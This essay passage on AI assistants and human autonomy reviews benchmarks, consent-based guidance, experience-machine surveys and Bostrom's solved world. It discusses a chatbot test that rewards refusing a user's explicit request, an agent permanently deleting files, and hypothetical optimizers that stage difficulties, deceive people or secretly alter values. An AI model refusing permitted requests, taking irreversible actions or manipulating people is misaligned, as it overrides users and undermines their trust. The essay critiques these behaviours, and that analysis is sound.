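The six tests differ in whether the chatbot scores well by doing what the user asked. The statistics student asked not to be told the answer, so a chatbot that tells her ignores her request. In the test about big decisions, the user asks the chatbot to decide, promises to act on its answer, and explains why she would rather not choose for herself, yet the chatbot scores well by refusing. Mill would probably approve, but Ruth would think it a poor adviser, and the firm in Valdman's argument would score close to zero however well it served its clients. Sturgeon and colleagues defend the test on the narrower grounds that nobody should rely on current chatbots for such a decision after a single message. That is sensible, but it depends on the quality of the advice, so it will weaken if the advice improves.

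They acknowledge other limits. The users are imaginary and write only in English. Each sends one message, so the tests can't detect dependence that grows over months. When 468 people graded some of the answers, o3's grades matched their average moderately well, and more closely than the people's grades matched one another. The newest models in the study are from August 2025, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

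Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not to use the scores as targets. An assistant that maximized them might respond to every request with a question, although many experienced users would prefer a reasonable guess straight away. It would then make its remaining decisions about when to help by following the deduction list, much as the AI on Joan's roof followed its bonus.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests models in 14 areas. Models did worst at supporting learning and skills, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9 per cent of cases, and next worst at supporting agency and purpose, at 56.0 per cent. They avoided the harmful behaviour connected with learning only 16.3 per cent of the time. In one test, models analysed and interpreted the data for a simulated student who was writing a psychology paper, and gave her poor feedback.

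When to ask first is a more pressing question now that assistants send emails and delete files. *DelegationBench* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up the generated files in her Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where she can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to obey, but deleting it permanently is not. Heitzig and Potham's robot would also hesitate before an action it couldn't undo, because obeying would end the person's power to change her mind.

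It is hard to tell whether real agents respond to this difference, because researchers usually measure how often a model's decisions agree with people's. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that a simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of ten models did. Yet when the researchers changed one important feature of a case, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. A rule that rarely responds to important features can therefore score higher on agreement than a model that does respond to them.

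### Who asked for the guidance?

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to go beyond preventing harm and build AI that helps people flourish. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They recognize that such an AI could easily become paternalistic, so they distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. In consented guidance, a user authorizes the system to help her act in line with her own longer-term goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else sets those goals for her. They think people should be free to choose either an assistant that just follows instructions or one that develops their abilities.

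Developers could write this choice into documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how their assistants should behave. In one training method, a model criticizes its own answers against written principles and is then trained on the result. Laukkonen and colleagues think such methods can teach virtues as well as prohibitions, though they currently lean towards safety.

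Consent would improve the test about big decisions. A chatbot could decide for Ruth if she had asked for that kind of help after thinking it over, and hold back for someone who had said she wanted to make her own choices. Relying on consent would also let the statistics student choose hints for the whole term without asking again every evening.

Suppose she does this in September, but at eleven one night in November she demands the answer because her homework is due at midnight. If the assistant refuses, it is enforcing her earlier wish against her present one, but if it gives in every time, the arrangement is worth very little to her. Like Heitzig and Potham's robot, it could remind her of what she chose, ask once whether she is sure, and then tell her the answer.

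## The sceptics: surveys on the experience machine and a world without needed work

The statistics student's assistant takes great care to protect her own part in the work. A sceptic would say that her part was not worth protecting. Perhaps people value effort and control mostly out of habit, and an optimizer would do more for them by ignoring the habit. The best-known evidence against this is that most people refuse Nozick's experience machine, so sceptics have examined why they refuse.

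### Would you leave the machine?

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students whether they would leave a simulated life. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, and others that their real selves were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people chiefly want contact with reality, nearly everyone in the Monaco group should choose to leave.

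But the students may have wanted to stay only because they imagined being used to the machine. To avoid this, Weijers (*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 2014) asked students whether a machine or reality would be better from now on for Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in each without knowing it and enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 2017) kept Boris but made his two possible futures equally happy. In an online survey, Weijers (*Experience Machine Experiments*, 2018) asked people to choose for themselves, and told some of them that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Hindriks and Douven (2018) offered some people a pill instead of Nozick's machine.

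| Study | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The pill | 53% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
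| Weijers (2018) | For yourself, with family and friends outside | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | For yourself, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so one student's answer changes a result by about four percentage points. Summaries sometimes report only that 13 per cent of his students chose reality, without mentioning that reality for those students meant being in prison.

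### How much is status quo bias?

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, would explain why most people won't enter the machine and why many who imagine already being inside won't leave. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, calls it the best explanation of why people usually refuse to enter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as an explanation and points out that people find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

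Weijers's own figures suggest a smaller role for the bias. Acceptance was about 40 points higher for the story about Boris than for Nozick's original. Weijers later attributed 16 of those points to removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, and 12 to choosing for a stranger. Only the remaining 12 came from splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives, the change designed to counter status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too, so the bias may account for between 12 and 24 points.

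Another of De Brigard's versions allows a rough estimate of how many people would choose reality without the bias. It told students only that their life outside the machine was nothing like the one they knew, and 41 per cent chose reality over staying inside, compared with 84 per cent in Weijers's test of Nozick's original. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the unbiased figure is halfway between, at a little over 60 per cent. This is only a guess, because different students answered differently worded questions, but it suggests that the bias explains only part of the preference for reality.

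Some of what looks like bias may also be sensible. According to Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, the philosopher Basil Smith argues that people are right to hold on to things they value, such as their relationships and their home. For example, a woman who turns down a better-paid job abroad to stay near her friends isn't being irrational.

Weijers's online survey supports Smith on this point. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent when family and friends had already gone into machines. Weijers concludes that reality matters less than people, and that respondents want to keep the experience of their relationships. But the machine offered enhanced versions of their favourite people in both surveys, so respondents who wanted only that experience could have had it in the first. The extra 26 per cent seem to have stayed out for the sake of the real people, as we would expect if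 they wanted free responses from others and not just the feeling of being loved.

### What people would trade

Rowland thinks many people hold a view he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. On this view, a real life is good for a person in itself, but a great deal of pleasure is better. That would explain why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for a real life in Monaco than for one in prison, and why Boris's advisers mostly chose the machine when it made him happier and reality when it didn't.

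Rowland's survey can't show how much reality is worth, though. A student who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, since Boris would lose nothing and reality might be worth something. Critics call this the freebie problem. They also object that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference, and that most gave as their reason that reality matters in itself.

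More people accept Hindriks and Douven's pill than the machine, but the pill also takes less away. Someone who swallows it still goes to work and talks to her actual husband, though her feelings may not fit her situation. So the result is compatible with people caring a lot about living their own lives.

Hardly any of these surveys test agency separately from reality. A small exception is an earlier version of the Boris story, mentioned in the notes to Weijers (2014). In that version, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, while in the later one they only felt as if they did. About 60 per cent chose the machine for Boris when the decisions were real and 55 per cent when they were illusory. The difference could be due to chance. If the effect of real decisions is this small, that is a problem for anyone who thinks that choosing for oneself is among the most important things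 in life. However, the decisions were about a fictional world, where little may seem to depend on them.

Participants in these surveys also didn't consider the case of a doctor who reads in the newspaper that the cure she was seeking has been found without her. She is in full contact with reality, and the only thing missing is her own part in the result. A person could refuse the experience machine because it would deceive them and still be happy to let other machines find every cure.

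### An attachment that outlives its use

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes what we come to want, and that because people who keep track of how things really are tend to be happier, we learn to want contact with reality for its own sake. On this view, the desire is like a habit that can outlast its usefulness, as when a man who grew up poor still saves string after making a fortune because he feels uneasy throwing it away. Roger Crisp (2006) makes a related suggestion about accomplishment. Early human groups needed skilled hunters and had good reason to admire them, and we may have inherited the admiration without asking whether being skilled is good for the hunter.

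These explanations apply especially to an optimizer, because it removes the connection that made the attachment useful. Joan's grandmother needed to mend roofs to stay dry. If a machine can keep Joan dry, her pride in mending the roof herself may be like the rich man's string.

Silverstein's argument requires pleasure to be behind all our desires, which is doubtful. An article from the John Templeton Foundation describes a choice between giving $100 to save several lives and taking a pill that makes you falsely believe you have done so. Anyone who would rather give the money wants more than the warm feeling. Silverstein could answer that an unconscious desire for pleasure still moves that person, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view. A weaker and more plausible claim is that people may refuse to enter Nozick's tank partly because the thought of climbing in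 is unpleasant, just as they put off going to the dentist.

Another reply to both explanations is that they would discredit pleasure too. Animals that enjoyed eating and mating left more offspring than animals that didn't, so we would probably think pleasure was good whether or not it was. If explaining where a value came from is enough to debunk it, the only value hedonists accept is debunked as well.

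Hedonists usually answer that pleasure is a special case because we know it is good by feeling it. Someone with a toothache doesn't need a theory to know that it would be better if the pain stopped. This seems right, but it shows only that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is. If hedonists can rely on pleasure seeming good to them, it is hard to see why the doctor can't say that finding the cure herself seems good to her.

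It is still worth asking whether people keep an attachment after learning what explains it. The rich man might laugh and throw away his string, while Joan might accept the explanation about her grandmother and still want to mend the roof. She could be mistaken, since an optical illusion can persist after we have measured the lines. But the explanation doesn't show that she is, and if she is happy to put up with the dripping, it is unclear what an optimizer would gain by correcting her.

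### Kraut's music lover

People who aren't hedonists can also doubt the value of self-authored goods. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends experientialism, the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one part of a good experience. He says you would be very disappointed if someone could give you the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound.

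Kraut imagines a three-year-old who enters Nozick's machine to taste chocolate cake for two years. When she comes out at five to choose again, she asks for more cake, because she has never known anything better. Her life is plainly going badly, but Kraut thinks this is because her experience is so narrow, not because the cake is simulated. A child who ate real cake all day without getting sick would be just as badly off.

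Kraut then imagines a man who seems to be sitting in a small concert hall, listening to Bach's sonatas for solo violin. There is no violinist, but the man hears every note as clearly as if there were one. Kraut thinks the man is no worse off for being wrong about where the music comes from. Readers of fiction likewise spend years absorbed in people who don't exist and whom they can't affect. If Nozick's objections implied that such a life has little value, Kraut says, Nozick's view would be uncomfortably close to that of Mr Gradgrind, the schoolmaster in Dickens's *Hard Times* who cares only about facts.

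The comparison with fiction leaves out that people who read *Madame Bovary* know Emma Bovary isn't real. A reader who believed in her, wrote to her every week and turned down invitations in case she visited would be in a sad position, however rich his inner life. The violin example supports Kraut better, because it hardly matters to the listener who is playing, unless he thinks the violinist is his daughter.

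An optimizer that followed Kraut's theory would also behave strangely. Kraut says that many of our best experiences involve overcoming difficulties and that a sense of accomplishment makes life go well. An optimizer that aimed at good experience would therefore have reason to stage difficulties, as Joan's AI did when it left her the last tile. It could also give Tom an actress good enough never to be found out. Kraut acknowledges that he hasn't dealt with false friends who betray us behind our backs, and his view is hardest to believe in cases like Tom's.

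Kraut's fallback position is that experientialism could be nearly true. Perhaps some goods are not experiences, but no amount of them is worth as much as enough good experience. He makes a similar claim when he says that a good human life of ordinary length is better than the life of an oyster that feels one faint pleasure, however many thousands of years the oyster lives. If real achievement ranks below good experience in the same way, an optimizer should provide the experience first and use achievement only to break ties. Kraut says our own experience justifies such rankings without further explanation. Many people would be confident that a human life is better than an oyster's, but far fewer would be confident that a happily deceived husband has nearly everything that matters.

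### Conly on choosing badly

Valdman argued that a competent firm could run Ruth's life without her losing anything of intrinsic value, but Ruth had agreed to this by hiring the firm. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that governments should sometimes stop people from making bad choices, whether or not they have agreed to it.

Conly starts from the psychology of decision-making. People are too optimistic about their own risks, give too much weight to the present, and keep making these mistakes even after someone explains them. A man may want above all to see his grandchildren grow up and yet smoke a packet a day. Conly would ban cigarettes. She thinks a ban respects what he wants from life and corrects only how he pursues it. Many smokers keep smoking despite warnings and gentle nudges, and she sees nothing respectful in letting a person ruin his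 plans because we prefer to think he is more rational than he is.

She supports such a law only if it prevents something that really does conflict with people's own long-term aims, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no less burdensome method would do as well. Her position is more careful than the title of her book suggests. It doesn't allow anyone to decide what people's aims should be, for example that the smoker should care less about his grandchildren and more about philosophy.

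The usual reply is that governments are biased too, and that officials don't know what each citizen wants. That is a good reason to keep most decisions away from actual governments, but a much weaker reason to keep them away from an optimizer that understands people better than they understand themselves. Anyone who defends autonomy only on the grounds that officials are incompetent will eventually have to concede.

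A better reply uses Conly's own distinction between means and ends. Smoking is a poor means for the man to reach old age, and few smokers would say that choosing cigarettes is an end in itself. But choosing Daniel herself is part of Ruth's end, so something is missing even if someone else chooses correctly for her. Conly's argument therefore seems strong for cigarettes and pensions but weak for decisions that people value making.

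Another difficulty is that bans that each pass the test may be harmful together. Suppose an optimizer considers a thousand restrictions, and each would help Ruth slightly more than losing that one choice would harm her. After it has imposed them all, she may have almost nothing left to decide, and may have become bad at deciding. The test would have to assess the restrictions as a whole, because assessing them one at a time misses this harm. Conly could accept that correction and still ban cigarettes.

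### Who pays for holding back?

So far the sceptics have asked whether self-authored goods are good for the people who have them. A more serious objection is that they leave other people worse off. Derek Parfit named the "Priority View", the idea that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Someone dying of a preventable disease is about as badly off as anyone can be, while the scientist who would like to discover the cure herself is usually fairly comfortable.

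Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 30 years. An optimizer could cure it today, or leave the cure to a team of 100 scientists who will find it a year from now. If it waits, people lose 1.5 million years of life, or 15,000 years for each scientist. No plausible theory makes an achievement worth that much, even before we give extra weight to the people who are dying. The same goes for letting a village drink dirty water so that its engineers can enjoy designing a well.

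Defenders of self-authored goods should accept this, and they can point out that illness and poverty destroy agency as well as comfort. A child who dies of malaria loses every later chance to choose or achieve anything, and a mother who spends four hours a day fetching water has little time left for plans of her own. An optimizer that promoted only self-authored goods would still have to cure malaria first.

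The objection leaves some of these goods almost untouched, because protecting them takes little from anyone in need:

- Achievement survives where nobody urgently needs the result, as with games, crosswords and the proof of a theorem without practical use. It doesn't survive as a reason to delay a cure.
- Understanding survives easily, since an optimizer can cure a disease today and explain the cure to anyone who is curious tomorrow.
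- Love and esteem survive because drugging Clara wouldn't feed anybody.
- Self-government survives in decisions that mainly affect the person making them. It is a poor excuse for letting Ruth's colleague go on altering patients' records.

It is harder to say how much weight authenticity deserves. An optimizer could secretly make every millionaire generous overnight and use their donations to end extreme poverty. If that were the only way, the case for doing it would be strong, and it would be difficult to tell a hungry family that the millionaires' old values mattered more. But a powerful optimizer would rarely have only that option. It could grow the food itself, or a government could tax the millionaires without changing their values.

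The priority objection gets weaker as emergencies like disease and poverty end. Nobody then suffers because a scientist is working on a problem that a machine could solve much faster, but her work also loses its urgent purpose.

### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom considers that world in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024). He supposes that technology is fully developed, that people have used it wisely, and that machines can do everything at least as well as any human. People can also alter their bodies and minds almost at will.

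Bostrom thinks losing paid work would be the smaller part of the change. People who retire on good pensions still exercise to stay healthy and study to learn. In his solved world, a treatment could keep them fit and an adjustment to the brain could teach them Italian. Machines might even be better at looking after children. He calls this deep redundancy, because it removes the practical reasons for leisure activities as well as jobs.

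The main loss is purpose, which here means having to do something because a result that matters depends on it. Bostrom also worries about interestingness. Technology could abolish boredom, since it is a feeling, but a life might still be objectively monotonous even if the person living it felt fascinated. The most important discoveries also can't be made again, as Lee Sedol and the mathematicians have found.

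Bostrom weighs these losses against five things that would remain. People could feel far more pleasure than anyone does now, and he thinks intellectuals are too quick to look down on this. The pleasure could come with rich experience, such as a deep appreciation of beauty or truth. People could be active for the sake of the activity, as dancers are. They could adopt artificial purposes, such as reaching a summit without taking the cable car. They could also keep their ties to other people and to traditions, some of which would give them things to do that no machine could do in their place. For example, if a man promised his dying father that he would tend the grave himself, a robot gardener couldn't keep that promise for him.

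Few people seem to want the first of these alone. When Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave them constant pleasure and nothing else, only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that we should want to achieve. Participants may have imagined this world as boring or disgusting, which the example rules out. Bostrom's utopia also offers much more than this version of Nozick's machine, which provides only pleasure.

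Artificial purposes are more controversial. Susan Wolf holds that a meaningful life requires active engagement in projects that have some worth beyond the enjoyment they bring. By that standard, a man who aims to balance 10,000 teaspoons hasn't made his life meaningful, even if he has had his brain adjusted so that nothing else seems to matter. Suits's Grasshopper feared that most people couldn't bear to learn they weren't useful. John Danaher is more hopeful, arguing in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people could flourish in a world of games, where they can still develop skills and virtues and make friends.

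Useful work depends on something being wrong, which also counts in Bostrom's favour. Firefighters are useful because buildings burn, and no decent firefighter would start a fire to feel needed again. But if fires stopped, she might reasonably miss the work and find that five-a-side football doesn't replace it. A loss can be real even when it would be wrong to undo it, and an optimizer that wanted to console her would do better to admit the loss than to tell her that football is just as important.

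Being needed by a particular person is different, because it doesn't require anything to be wrong. A six-year-old may want her father to read the bedtime story even though a machine reads it better, because the story isn't all she wants. In Bostrom's solved world, he keeps this purpose for as long as she wants him to read. To preserve that purpose, an optimizer that could make her prefer the machine would have to leave her preference alone.
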